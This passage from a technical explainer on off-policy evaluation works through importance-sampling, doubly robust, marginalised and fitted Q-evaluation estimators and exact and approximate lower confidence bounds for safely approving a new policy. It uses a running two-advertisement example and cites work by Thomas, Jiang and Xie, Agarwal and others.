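If the candidate is better than the current policy, this error only makes the test too cautious. If the candidate is worse, the error makes it look as good as the current policy. Suppose the bank also has an advertisement C that nobody clicks, and that each visitor comes once. The current policy shows C to 1 visitor in 1,000 and otherwise chooses between A and B as before. The candidate shows C to half of the visitors, so its performance is 0.13, compared with about 0.26 for the current policy. A log of 100 visitors has a 90 percent chance of containing no display of C. In that case every weight is the same, about 0.5. The weighted estimate then equals the average return in the log, typically about 0.26, so the candidate looks as good as the current policy. The ordinary estimate multiplies the same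 average by 0.5, which gives the correct value, 0.13.

Overlap holds in this example, so a check for zero probabilities would not reveal the problem. The low variance also makes the estimate look misleadingly precise. Thomas therefore asks users of the weighted version whether they can accept a lower bound that, when the candidate is worse than the best behaviour policy, may apply to that behaviour policy instead of the candidate. This is a serious objection to using the weighted version in a safety test. A simple precaution is to check the mean weight, which should be close to 1 but is about 0.5 in the log without C.

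The weighted and per-decision ideas can also be combined. An early version divided by the sum of the weights from all steps. Thomas shows that this converges to the wrong value, and that when rewards are undiscounted and the policies are identical, the result is too small by a factor equal to the number of steps. His corrected version computes a separate weighted average for the reward at each step and adds the averages. In the running example, its large-sample variance is 0.386. In a maze experiment with rewards spread over about 100 steps, its mean squared error averaged a quarter of the plain weighted version's.

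### The doubly robust estimator

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the returns and use importance sampling only to correct the prediction errors. A *value function* Q̂(s, a) predicts the total remaining reward if the system takes action a in state s and then follows the candidate policy. V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over actions, weighted by the candidate's action probabilities.

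*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea from single decisions to sequences. Starting at the last step and working backwards, it computes

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + uₜ × (rₜ + γ × DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

where uₜ is the ratio of the two action probabilities at step t, and DR after the last step is zero. The value at the first step is the estimate for that trajectory.

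For example, a visitor sees B and clicks, then sees A and does not click. Each click adds 0.5 to the return, and we assume Q̂ is exactly right.

1. On the second visit, V̂ is 0.19, the reward is 0, and Q̂ for A is 0.10. The result is 0.19 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.10) = 0.14.
2. On the first visit, V̂ is 0.38, the reward is 0.5, and Q̂ for B is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. The result is 0.38 + 3 × (0.5 + 0.14 − 0.44) = 0.98.

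The estimate is the average over all trajectories. It is unbiased however poor Q̂ is, provided that overlap holds, the action probabilities are correct, and Q̂ does not depend on the evaluation trajectories. The analyst can fit Q̂ on the data that trained the candidate, but needs separate data for the evaluation. The method is called "doubly robust" because, when the action probabilities are also unknown, the estimate converges to the true value if either the probabilities or the value function is correctly specified.

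The quality of Q̂ affects the variance:

| Click rates that Q̂ assumes | Variance in the example |
|---|---|
| 0 for both (the same as per-decision importance sampling) | 0.739 |
| 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B (the true rates swapped) | 0.507 |
| 0.26 for both | 0.451 |
| 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B (the true rates) | 0.362 |
| 1.5 for both (impossible) | 1.864 |

Even a crude guess at the value function helps, because per-decision importance sampling is equivalent to guessing that nobody ever clicks. A wildly wrong value function increases the variance but adds no bias.

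A perfect value function still leaves a variance of 0.362. The paper separates the variance into parts caused by the choice of actions, the rewards and the movement between states, and shows that a good Q̂ reduces only the first. Even a good Q̂ cannot predict which individual visitor will click. The paper also describes a version that reduces the variance from movement between states, but it needs the transition probabilities, so it is no longer model-free. Q̂ does not require a model, because the analyst can fit the value function directly to the logged rewards.

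The estimate has two drawbacks for a safety test. First, individual terms can be negative. With the exact Q̂, for example, a visitor who sees B twice and never clicks contributes −2.62. Second, the estimate loses the protection that ordinary importance sampling has when overlap fails. If the log never contains some action, V̂ still includes a prediction for it, and no observed reward can correct that prediction. If the prediction is too high, the candidate looks better than it is.

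### What happens with long trajectories

In the running example, the mean squared ratio at each step is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. The steps are independent, so the mean squared weight doubles with every step and reaches 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, after 20 steps. An effective sample size of 250 would then require about 262 million logged trajectories.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps. They explain that importance sampling ignores the states and treats every sequence of actions as a separate branch of a tree, so the log has to contain the sequences that the candidate would produce. In the 20-step version of the example, the candidate shows B at least 12 times to about 60 percent of visitors, while the behaviour policy does so for about 1 in 10,000. Yet every log contains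 plenty of displays of both advertisements, which is enough to work out how the candidate would perform.

The effective sample size computed from a log can be far too high. About two thirds of the mean squared weight at 20 steps comes from trajectories with at least 18 displays of B. The behaviour policy produces these about three times in 100 billion, so a realistic log has none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) demonstrates the same effect. In its example, the true variance of the weight rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 billion at 64, but the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32. If the policies are known, working out the expected growth from the step ratios is safer than relying on the logged weights.

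This growth also affects weighted and doubly robust versions. In the 20-step example, a doubly robust estimate with a perfect value function has a variance of about 1,260. One way to limit the growth is to change the policy less, but larger improvements need larger changes, which are harder to verify from long trajectories. If the candidate showed B with probability 0.25 instead of 0.6, the mean squared weight after 20 steps would be only 1.36, and 1,000 trajectories would have an effective size of about 730. But the candidate's performance would be 0.275, only 0.015 above the baseline.

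The alternative is to assume more about the environment. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* warns that every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible. This applies to the three remedies below, each of which reduces variance somewhat at the risk of adding bias.

### Leaving out states where the choice hardly matters

*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) drops some states and computes the weight from only the ratios in the remaining states. Suppose 15 of a visitor's 20 visits are to a page where nobody looks at the advertisements. Dropping that page leaves five ratios, and the mean squared weight falls from about a million to 2⁵ = 32.

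The estimate is then for a mixed policy that follows the candidate in the kept states and the behaviour policy in the dropped ones. The bias is the difference between the mixed policy's performance and the candidate's. It is zero if the choice of action in the dropped states affects neither the rewards nor the later states. If the candidate does worse than the behaviour policy in those states, the estimate is too high. A firm could avoid this bias by deploying the mixed policy instead of the candidate, if it chose the dropped states before looking at the test data.

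Bossens and Thomas propose two ways to find states to drop. The first searches through sets of states for the one with the lowest estimated error, testing whether the dropped part of the weight covaries with the rest of the weighted return. The second drops a state if all actions in it have nearly the same estimated value. It takes less computation, but their version builds a model to estimate those values. In four test domains, the state-based estimators had lower variance and were more accurate than the original estimators. An older method, incremental importance sampling, drops early steps instead and keeps only the most recent ratios. This is less suitable when trajectories can be in different situations at the same step.

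### Weighting states instead of histories

*Marginalised importance sampling* replaces the product of ratios with one ratio for the present situation. If d^π(s, a) is the probability that the candidate is in state s and takes action a at step t, and d^β(s, a) is the same probability under the behaviour policy, the estimate from one trajectory is

Σ γ^(t−1) × [d^π(sₜ, aₜ) / d^β(sₜ, aₜ)] × rₜ

Suppose the state on the second visit records whether the visitor clicked on the first. Under the candidate policy, 38 percent of visitors have clicked, compared with 26 percent in the log, so for a visitor who clicked, the state contributes a ratio of 0.38/0.26 = 1.46. The analyst multiplies this by the ratio for the current action and ignores the earlier actions, so even the hundredth visit would need only two factors.

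In the running example, clicks depend only on the current advertisement, so the state makes no difference and the weight is just the current ratio. The variance is 0.398 with two visits and 0.040 with 20.

However, the environment's transition probabilities no longer cancel. They affect how often the candidate would reach a state, so the analyst has to estimate the state ratio from data. Bossens and Thomas describe one version that updates the state probabilities step by step with estimated transitions, which is close to building a model. Another version estimates the long-run ratio, but assumes that the process settles into a stable pattern with a finite number of states. Both need the recorded state to contain everything relevant to the future. If regular customers behave differently from new ones and the log does not distinguish them, the estimate can be wrong however large the log is,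 whereas ordinary importance sampling would still be unbiased.

Estimating the action probabilities can improve ordinary importance sampling. But Zhou and colleagues found that letting those estimates depend on earlier states and actions raises both the bias and the variance of marginalised importance sampling.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* uses no weights at all. It learns the candidate's value function by a series of regressions, and the estimate is the average predicted value at the start of a trajectory. The data are single steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state s′. In round k, the analyst fits a function fₖ(s, a) that predicts the target

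r + γ × Σ π(a′|s′) × fₖ₋₁(s′, a′), summed over the actions a′,

starting from f₀ = 0. With two visits, the running example needs two rounds:

1. The first round predicts the immediate reward, which averages 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B. Under the candidate's probabilities, a last visit is worth 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.19.
2. The second round adds 0.19 to the reward of the first visit. This gives 0.29 for A and 0.44 for B, and an average of 0.38 under the candidate.

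Fitting a value function requires neither a model nor the logged action probabilities. It also works with logs that have missing steps, as long as each recorded step is complete. The log needs to contain the states the candidate policy would reach and the actions it would take there, but not whole sequences of them. In Jiang and Xie's error bounds, the factor for importance sampling is the largest action ratio raised to the power of the horizon, which is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, in the 20-step example. For methods that fit a value function, the corresponding factor is the largest ratio of how often a state-action pair occurs under the candidate to how often it occurs in the log, which is 3 in the same example.

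Those limits depend on which functions the regression can represent. Each round fits a new target, so the function class must contain the correct prediction for every target that could arise, as well as the correct value function. This condition is called *Bellman completeness*. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result that the method can diverge without it, even with unlimited data and a class that contains the correct value function.

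A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that all rewards are zero, the first of two states always leads to the second, and the second always leads back to itself. Both states then have a true value of zero. The regression has one parameter, x, and predicts x for the first state and 2x for the second, so x = 0 gives the correct values. If half of the data comes from each state, least squares multiplies x by 1.2γ in every round. With γ = 0.95, x grows from 1 to about 700 after 50 rounds.

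A larger class of functions does not necessarily solve the problem. Jiang and Xie point out that it may violate the condition more than a smaller class does, whereas in ordinary regression extra flexibility at least reduces the approximation error. If the estimate is wrong but does not diverge, the error is harder to notice, because the analyst generally cannot measure this bias from the log.

### Choosing between the estimators

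The variances below are for one trajectory of the running example. Dividing them by the number of trajectories gives the variance of the estimate. Running the candidate policy itself would give a per-trajectory variance of 0.118 with two steps and 0.012 with 20.

| Estimator | Bias | Two steps | 20 steps | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | None | 1.237 | 245,000 | Action probabilities |
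| Per-decision | None | 0.739 | 4,300 | Rewards for each step |
| Weighted | Towards the behaviour policy in small samples | 0.531 | 21,600 | Enough relevant trajectories |
| Doubly robust, exact value function | None | 0.362 | 1,260 | Separate data for the value function |
| Marginalised, exact ratios | None | 0.398 | 0.040 | Complete states and accurate ratios |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, separate value for each advertisement | None in this example | 0.241 | 0.024 | Complete states and a suitable class of functions |

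The figures for weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation apply to large samples. At 20 steps, the weighted version would need logs far larger than any firm is likely to have. In smaller logs, its estimate stays between 0 and 1, and the error appears as bias instead. The last two rows also make their methods look better than they might elsewhere, because the example has a very simple state. On a real website, errors in the state ratios or the value function could be much larger than the variance.

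*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes *double reinforcement learning*, which combines the last two methods. It replaces the products in the doubly robust estimator with marginalised weights and uses a fitted value function for the predictions. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the value function, so two moderately accurate estimates can give a good result. If both errors shrink fast enough as the data grows, the method reaches the lowest variance possible under its assumptions. It is therefore a strong choice for estimating performance over many steps, but the analyst still has to trust that the recorded states are complete.

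An exact safety test needs independent terms that don't overestimate the new policy's value on average, and only some estimators provide them. Ordinary importance sampling does, and so does the per-decision version when rewards are non-negative. The doubly robust estimator also qualifies if overlap holds and the value function comes from separate data. Weighted importance sampling, estimated state ratios and fitted Q-evaluation do not meet this condition in general, so tests that use them are usually semi-safe at best. The unbiased estimators are practical for trajectories of a few steps, but not for 20 steps with a substantially different policy. In that case, the firm has to choose between a smaller change, stronger assumptions and keeping the current policy.

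## Pooling data from several behaviour policies

Firms update their systems, so a log often contains trajectories from several behaviour policies. Suppose the firm in the running example also ran a second policy that showed A and B equally often, and logged 1,000 trajectories under each policy. For the second policy, the ratios are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for A and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for B. A visitor who saw B twice therefore has a weight of 1.44 under the second policy, compared with 9 under the first.

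### Why more data can make the estimate worse

The variance of a weighted return is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. For the second policy, the mean square is made up as follows:

| Times the visitor saw B | Share of the second log | Weight | Mean squared return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.120 | 0.012 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.225 | 0.104 |
| Two | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.375 | 0.194 |

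The contributions add up to 0.310, and subtracting 0.38² = 0.144 leaves a variance of 0.166. The same calculation for the first policy gives 1.237. With 1,000 trajectories from each policy, the two separate estimates have variances of 0.000166 and 0.001237.

The plain average of all 2,000 weighted returns is the average of those two estimates, so its variance is

(0.001237 + 0.000166)/4 = 0.000351.

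This is more than twice the variance from the second log alone, so the analyst would do better to discard the first log. With two logs of equal size, discarding the noisier one helps whenever its variance is more than three times the other's. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example with a single decision and one record from each of two policies. Dropping the record from the less suitable policy cuts the variance from 64.27 to 4.27.

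The problem grows with the number of steps, because each weight is a product over the steps. If each visitor came only once, the variances would be 0.796 and 0.280, and plain pooling would help slightly.

### Three ways to weight the trajectories

The basic method is ordinary importance sampling with *own-policy weights*. Each weight is the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

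The second method, the *balance heuristic*, treats the whole log as if it came from a mixture of the behaviour policies:

1. Compute the probability of the trajectory's actions under every behaviour policy.
2. Average these probabilities, counting each policy in proportion to its share of the log.
3. Divide the probability under the candidate by this average.
4. Multiply by the return and average over all the trajectories.

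If policy βₖ produced nₖ of the n trajectories, the weight is

w = Pr(τ|π) / Σ (nₖ/n) Pr(τ|βₖ), summed over the behaviour policies.

The environment's factors still cancel. A visitor who saw B twice has a weight of 0.36/(0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.36/0.145 = 2.48, whichever policy was running. The weighted returns now have a variance of 0.1496 in the first log and 0.4517 in the second, so the variance of the estimate is (0.1496 + 0.4517)/4,000 = 0.000150.

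*Precision weighting* keeps the own-policy weights but gives the noisier log less influence:

1. Compute a separate estimate from each log.
2. Divide 1 by the variance of each estimate to get its precision.
3. Average the estimates in proportion to their precisions.

Here the first log gets 12 percent of the total and the second gets 88 percent. The variance is 1/(1/0.001237 + 1/0.000166) = 0.000146.

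| Data and method | Variance of the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Second log only | 0.000166 | 0.0129 |
| Both logs, own-policy weights | 0.000351 | 0.0187 |
| Both logs, mixture weights | 0.000150 | 0.0123 |
| Both logs, precision weights | 0.000146 | 0.0121 |

Mixture weights also require each trajectory's probability under the policies that did not produce it. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because a firm can store the code of its old policies. It is harder to meet if people made some of the decisions or an old version no longer runs.

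Mixture weights need less overlap, because each trajectory that the candidate might produce only has to be possible under at least one behaviour policy. Suppose the first policy had always shown A. Mixture weights would still give an unbiased estimate, while the plain average would have an expected value of 0.206 instead of 0.38. Precision weighting would do even worse, with an expected value of 0.036, because the first log's weighted returns would average only 0.032 but hardly vary, so that log would get 99 percent of the total weight. An analyst should therefore check overlap for each log separately before using precision weights.

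### Choosing between mixture and precision weights

Agarwal and colleagues prove that neither mixture weights nor precision weights give a higher variance than plain pooling, provided the precision weights use the true variances. They could not prove that either method is always better than the other. In their experiments, which turned three labelled datasets into simulated logs, precision weights did better when the two behaviour policies were very different, and mixture weights when they were similar. The better method also varies in the running example. Precision weights are slightly better with two visits, but with one visit their variance is 0.000207, compared with 0.000203 for mixture weights.

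Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) prove in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* that, for single decisions, combining mixture weights with an accurate value function, as in the doubly robust estimator, gives the lowest variance. Once the analyst has both, knowing which policy produced each record cannot reduce the variance further. The policies in the running example ignore earlier clicks, so the two visits amount to a single choice among four sequences of advertisements, and the theorem applies. With the exact expected return for each sequence, the variance falls to 0.000087.

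Because the value function has errors in practice, Kallus and colleagues also propose choosing it to minimise the estimator's variance, given that the number of records from each policy is fixed. In simulations based on handwritten digits, this reduced the error by up to 45 percent compared with a version that ignored the fixed numbers. The doubly robust estimator with mixture weights is therefore the better choice for a firm with logs from several policies and a reasonable value function, at least for single decisions. Precision weights remain useful when the analyst knows each trajectory's probability only under the policy that produced it.

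### Averaging whole trajectories, not single steps

The mixture must average the probabilities of whole trajectories, not multiply the average action probabilities from each step. In the example, B has an average probability of 0.35 per visit, so multiplying the averages would give two Bs a probability of 0.35² = 0.1225 instead of 0.145. Their weight would be 2.94 instead of 2.48, and the estimate would average 0.398 instead of 0.38.

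More data does not remove this error, which is dangerous in a safety test because it overestimates the new policy's return. With 20 visits, the shortcut's estimate would average about 4.5, although no return can exceed 1. Checking the mean weight would reveal the mistake, because it would be about 10.6 instead of 1.

Averaging step by step is wrong because the same policy served a visitor on both visits. Someone who saw B the first time was probably served by the second policy, and so was more likely to see B again. It would be correct only if the system had chosen between the two policies afresh at each visit.

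Marginalised importance sampling uses a mixture at each step because it weights the present situation instead of the history, but Kallus and colleagues show that this mixture has to include how often each behaviour policy reaches a state. Suppose the state on the second visit records whether the visitor clicked on the first. The first policy gets 26 percent of its visitors into the "clicked" state and the second gets 35 percent. Among those visitors, the share who see B next is (0.26 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5)/(0.26 + 0.35) = 0.372, whereas the plain average of the two policies' probabilities of showing B is 0.35.

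### Setting precision weights on separate data

The true variances are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them. In simulations, Agarwal and colleagues computed the precision weights from the same log they used for the estimate and came close to the best possible variance with a few hundred records. However, computing the weights from the evaluation data makes the terms depend on each other, so the bound is no longer exact.

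A small log can also look more precise than it is. If the first log had only 50 visitors, there would be a 13 percent chance that none of them saw B twice. In that case, the log's average would typically be about 0.21 and its measured variance about 0.13, which is lower than the second log's 0.166 even though the first log's true variance is 1.237. The first log would then get too much influence, and its estimate would be too low.

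*Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (Lai, Zou and Song, 2020) extends precision weighting to multi-step trajectories. It uses half of the data to set the weights and the other half to compute the estimate. In a simulated recommender system with five behaviour policies, precision weighting with one weight per policy reduced the error of both ordinary and weighted importance sampling. With a single behaviour policy, it did worse than the standard estimators because only half of the data went into the estimate. Separate weights for each time step should in theory do better still, but for these two estimators they did worse than one weight per policy, possibly because they require estimating many more variances and covariances.

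In the running example, giving up half of the data would double the variance to 0.000293, which is higher than the variance from using the whole second log alone. If the analyst already keeps separate data for training the candidate, that data can also supply the precision weights, so no more data has to be set aside. *Cross-fitting*, in which two halves of the data swap roles and the analyst averages the results, also uses all the data. It keeps the estimate unbiased, as Kallus and colleagues show, but the terms still depend on each other.

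The weights do not have to be very accurate. A fixed split of 20 and 80 percent gives a variance of 0.000156, against 0.000146 for the best split. *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2019) proposes a rule that sets the weights without using the data, for a series of estimates that become more precise over time. It weights the k-th estimate in proportion to √k. If the variance of the k-th estimate is proportional to k^(−y), with y between 0 and 1, the combined estimate has at most 9/8 of the lowest possible variance. The running example is outside that range because the second variance is less than a seventh of the first, and the rule would give a variance of 0.000269.

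### What pooling does to an exact bound

Trajectories from different policies can be independent without having the same distribution. Anderson's inequality, a bound computed from the whole sorted sample, cannot be used for such data because, as Thomas and colleagues note, it is valid only for identically distributed data. Their own bound, which caps every weighted return at a threshold, allows different distributions but assumes that no weighted return has an expected value above the candidate policy's performance.

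Own-policy weights meet this condition, but mixture weights do not. In the example, the mixture-weighted returns average 0.227 in the first log and 0.533 in the second, and only the average over both logs is 0.38.

The proof still works if all the trajectories share one threshold c. It divides each cut return by its threshold and then averages the results. With a common threshold, the expected value of this average is at most 0.38/c, because cutting can only lower the returns. The rest of the proof requires only this bound. With different thresholds, the log with the smaller threshold gets more weight. If the thresholds were 10 for the first log and 2.5 for the second, the lower bound would approach (0.227/10 + 0.533/2.5)/(1/10 + 1/2.5) = 0.472 as the logs grew, well above the true value of 0.38.

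The shares in the mixture must also match the shares in the test data. If the analyst computed the weights for equal shares but tested on 500 trajectories from the first policy and 1,500 from the second, the estimate would average 0.457. When Thomas and colleagues set aside some data to choose the threshold, they take the same fraction of each policy's data, so the shares are the same in both parts.

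With own-policy weights, it is valid to give each log a different threshold c. The truncated bound counts each trajectory in proportion to 1/c, so the choice of thresholds can also replace precision weighting. The largest possible weighted return is 9 in the first log and 1.44 in the second. Using these values as thresholds truncates no returns and gives the logs 14 and 86 percent of the total weight, for a variance of 0.000147. These thresholds depend only on the policies, so the analyst can set them without looking at any returns.

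There are two ways to make Anderson's inequality usable with mixture weights. A firm that is still collecting data can assign each new visitor at random to one of the policies for all of their visits. If the analyst uses the assignment probabilities as the shares, the trajectories are identically distributed. The variance is somewhat higher, 0.000162 instead of 0.000150, because the number of visitors from each policy now varies by chance. With an existing log, the analyst can pair each trajectory from the first policy with one from the second and average their weighted returns. The 1,000 averages are independent and identically distributed, each with an expected value of 0.38, but the bound then has only half as many terms. Kallus and colleagues use a similar device in their proofs, treating a fixed set of records from all the policies as one observation.

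### Data gathered adaptively

Later behaviour policies often depend on earlier data. When Thomas runs his method repeatedly, the result of the safety test on the first batch determines which policy collects the second. The trajectories are then not independent, even if each visitor behaves independently of the others.

If the candidate is chosen in advance and the total number of trajectories is fixed, own-policy weights keep the estimate unbiased, because the expected value of each weighted return equals the candidate's performance whatever happened earlier. The weighted returns can still depend on earlier ones, so an exact bound has to allow for this dependence, as martingale bounds do.

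Mixture weights are more fragile because the shares are not known until collection ends. Suppose each visitor comes only once and the first policy serves visitor 1. The firm keeps that policy for visitor 2 if visitor 1 clicks, and otherwise switches to the second policy. With mixture weights based on the final log, the estimate averages 0.42 instead of 0.38. Visitor 1's clicks never get the mixture weights, because the firm switches only when visitor 1 does not click. Those weights would be lower on average for these clicks and would offset the second policy's higher average.

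*Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) studies a related problem for single decisions, in which a firm can buy more records from several existing policies at different prices. The algorithm buys each record from the policy with the largest expected reduction in variance per unit of cost. Biswas and Zhu prove that if each policy's share of the records converges as the data grows, the doubly robust estimator with mixture weights has the same large-sample distribution as if the final shares had been fixed from the start. In simulations, including one based on an AIDS treatment trial, the algorithm did better than standard ways of dividing the budget. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, so a safety test that relies on it is semi-safe.

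When improvement is repeated, Thomas tests the second candidate on the test data from both batches. The first batch's test data helped decide which policy collected the second batch, and part of the second batch was used to train the candidate, so the candidate depends indirectly on some of the data used to test it. A cautious firm can avoid this by testing the second candidate only on the second batch's test data. Once the collecting policy is fixed, those trajectories are independent of each other and of the candidate's training data. If that test data were 1,000 trajectories collected by the second policy in the running example, the variance would be 0.000166, slightly more than the 0.000150 from pooling both logs with mixture weights.

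## Turning the estimate into a lower bound

With 1,000 trajectories, the estimate of 0.38 for the candidate in the running example has a standard error of 0.035. The estimate alone does not justify a change, so the safety test uses a lower confidence bound. The analyst subtracts a margin from the estimate and approves the candidate if the result is at least the baseline of 0.26. If the margin is too narrow, the error rate can rise above δ, but a wide margin makes the test reject good candidates unless the log is very large.

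In the formulas below, X is the weighted return of one trajectory, X̄ is its average over n trajectories, and b is the largest possible value of X. In the example b is 9, which X reaches when a visitor sees B twice and clicks both times. All results use δ = 0.05 and, unless stated otherwise, ordinary importance sampling on the log from the first behaviour policy.

### Three exact bounds

*Hoeffding's inequality* needs only independent values between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

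ρ(π) ≥ X̄ − b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin doesn't depend on how much the returns vary, so it has to be wide enough for the worst case, in which every X is either 0 or b. In the example, the variance would be about 20 in that worst case, but it is actually 1.237. With 1,000 trajectories, the margin is 0.348 and the bound is only 0.032.

The *empirical Bernstein inequality* also uses the sample variance V:

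ρ(π) ≥ X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The first margin reflects the variation in the log. The second allows for the chance that the log contains too few of the rare large values and so shows too little variation. The range b is now divided by roughly n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks faster as n grows. In the example, the two margins are 0.096 and 0.078, which gives a bound of 0.207.

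*Anderson's inequality* uses the whole sorted sample. If z₁ to zₙ are the weighted returns in ascending order and z₀ = 0, then

ρ(π) ≥ zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) × min(1, i/n + ε), summed from i = 0 to n − 1, where ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With high probability, the share of logged trajectories with weighted returns below any value is within ε of the true share, for all values at once. The bound is therefore computed for the worst case that fits the log, in which the largest weighted returns, a share ε of the total, should have been zero. With 1,000 trajectories, ε is 4.3 percent. Weighted returns of 4.5 and 9 make up only 3 percent of a typical log but contribute 0.18 of the estimate of 0.38. The bound counts all of them and some of the next largest as zero, which leaves 0.181. It has the advantage of depending only on the largest value in the log, not on b.

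None of the three bounds reaches 0.26, so the firm would keep its current policy even though the candidate is much better. To approve the candidate, the firm would need about 1,680 trajectories with the empirical Bernstein bound, about 6,600 with Anderson's and about 8,400 with Hoeffding's.

A better estimator also reduces the data needed. Per-decision importance sampling lowers the variance in the example to 0.739 and the largest possible value to 6. The empirical Bernstein bound then rises from 0.207 to 0.254, and about 1,070 trajectories would be enough. The estimator matters even more for long trajectories. In the 20-step version of the example, ordinary importance sampling has a variance of 245,000, and even a normal approximation would need about 46 million trajectories.

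Thomas and colleagues show that an analyst can also fix the lower bound and solve the formula for δ. For a baseline of 0.26 and 1,000 trajectories, the empirical Bernstein bound gives a confidence of 78 percent, from which the firm can see how far the candidate was from passing. Relaxing δ afterwards would void the guarantee, which holds only for a δ chosen in advance.

### Cutting off the upper tail

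The range b grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the bounds that depend on it soon become useless. Thomas and colleagues solve this by capping each weighted return at a threshold c, so that Y is the smaller of X and c. With one threshold for all trajectories, their bound is

ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V_Y are the sample mean and variance of the capped values. The proof is short:

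1. Y is never larger than X, so its expected value is no higher than that of X, which is at most ρ(π).
2. Y lies between 0 and c. The empirical Bernstein inequality therefore gives a lower bound on the expected value of Y, with c in place of b.
3. A lower bound on something that is no higher than ρ(π) is also a lower bound on ρ(π).

The second step requires the trajectories to be independent and every X to be nonnegative. If X could be negative, the cap would remove only one of two long tails. Computing the bound does not require knowing an upper limit on the weights, which can be hard to work out for a realistic system. The bound also holds when overlap fails, because the expected value of X is still at most ρ(π).

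The cap lowers the average as well as the range. In the example, c = 4.5 reduces the expected value from 0.38 to 0.335 because it halves the largest weighted return. With 1,000 trajectories, the bound still rises from 0.207 to 0.226. With c = 1.5, the expected value falls to 0.245, which is below the baseline, so the candidate would be very unlikely to pass however large the log. The best threshold rises with the size of the log, because the margin for the range shrinks while the loss from capping stays the same.

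### Choosing the threshold on separate data

The threshold c must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Thomas gives two reasons. If c depends on the other trajectories, the capped values are no longer independent. If it depends on the trajectory being capped, c is random and related to that trajectory's return, which changes the expected value in the proof. More simply, any bound could be wrong, and an analyst who tries many thresholds and keeps the highest bound is more likely to keep a wrong one.

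Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the data to choose the threshold:

1. Compute the mean and variance of the capped returns in the small part for a range of values of c.
2. Put them into the formula for the bound, with n equal to the size of the large part.
3. Choose the c that gives the highest predicted bound. It must be at least 1, because the true performance can be as high as 1.
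4. Compute the actual bound on the remaining 19 twentieths, using this c.

A poor choice of c lowers the bound but does not invalidate it. In the example, the last 950 trajectories with c = 4.5 give a bound of 0.222, which is still above the 0.207 from all 1,000 without a cap. But the procedure chooses c from only 50 trajectories, one twentieth of the log, and there is a 22 percent chance that none of them has a weighted return of 4.5 or 9. It would then set c to 1.5 or less, and the bound would be at most 0.195.

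In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside one fifth of the data instead and accepts that some or all of it may be wasted. With 200 trajectories, the chance that this share contains none of the large values is only 0.2 percent, but even with c = 4.5 the bound falls to 0.208. He leaves the best split as an open problem. Since Thomas and colleagues call their way of choosing c ad hoc, a firm with a small log has reason to prefer the larger share.

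An earlier method by Bottou and others sets importance weights to zero if they are at or above the fifth largest in the log. This discards those trajectories instead of capping their weights. The guarantee is only approximate because the cut-off comes from the same data as the bound. Thomas nevertheless found this method's bound looser than the exact truncated bound in every experiment on his grid maze, even when both used ordinary importance sampling. He thinks the truncated bound was tighter because its threshold was better chosen, although capping instead of discarding may also have helped.

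### The bounds on Mountain Car

The differences are much larger with long trajectories. Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on a simplified Mountain Car task with 20 steps, using 100,000 trajectories from a mediocre policy to evaluate a slightly changed one. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion, because the most extreme ratio could occur at every step.

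| Bound | 95 percent lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are negative, and performance cannot be, so they give no information. They fail because they allow for values of a billion, which never occur in practice. Anderson's bound avoids this problem but loses much of the upper tail. A threshold of around 100 worked best for the truncated bound and affected only a few trajectories.

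The comparison covers one pair of policies on one task, but Thomas found a similar ranking in his mazes. The truncated bound was the best exact bound in almost every case, and Anderson's was better only when there were so few trajectories that both were of little use. He also tested a bound based on the median of several group averages, which still depends on the range and never rose above zero.

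In the running example, the truncated bound is less useful because b is only 9. Including the data set aside for the threshold, it would need about 1,760 trajectories to reach the baseline, slightly more than the plain empirical Bernstein bound needs.

### Student's t-test and the bootstrap

The exact bounds hold for every distribution that meets their conditions, including some much worse than the real one. In the maze experiments, their error rates were close to zero, although 5 percent was permitted. Approximate methods narrow the margin by assuming more about the distribution of X̄, but their error rate is only approximately δ, which makes the safety test semi-safe.

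*Student's t-test* assumes that X̄ is normally distributed. Its bound is

ρ(π) ≥ X̄ − t × √(V/n),

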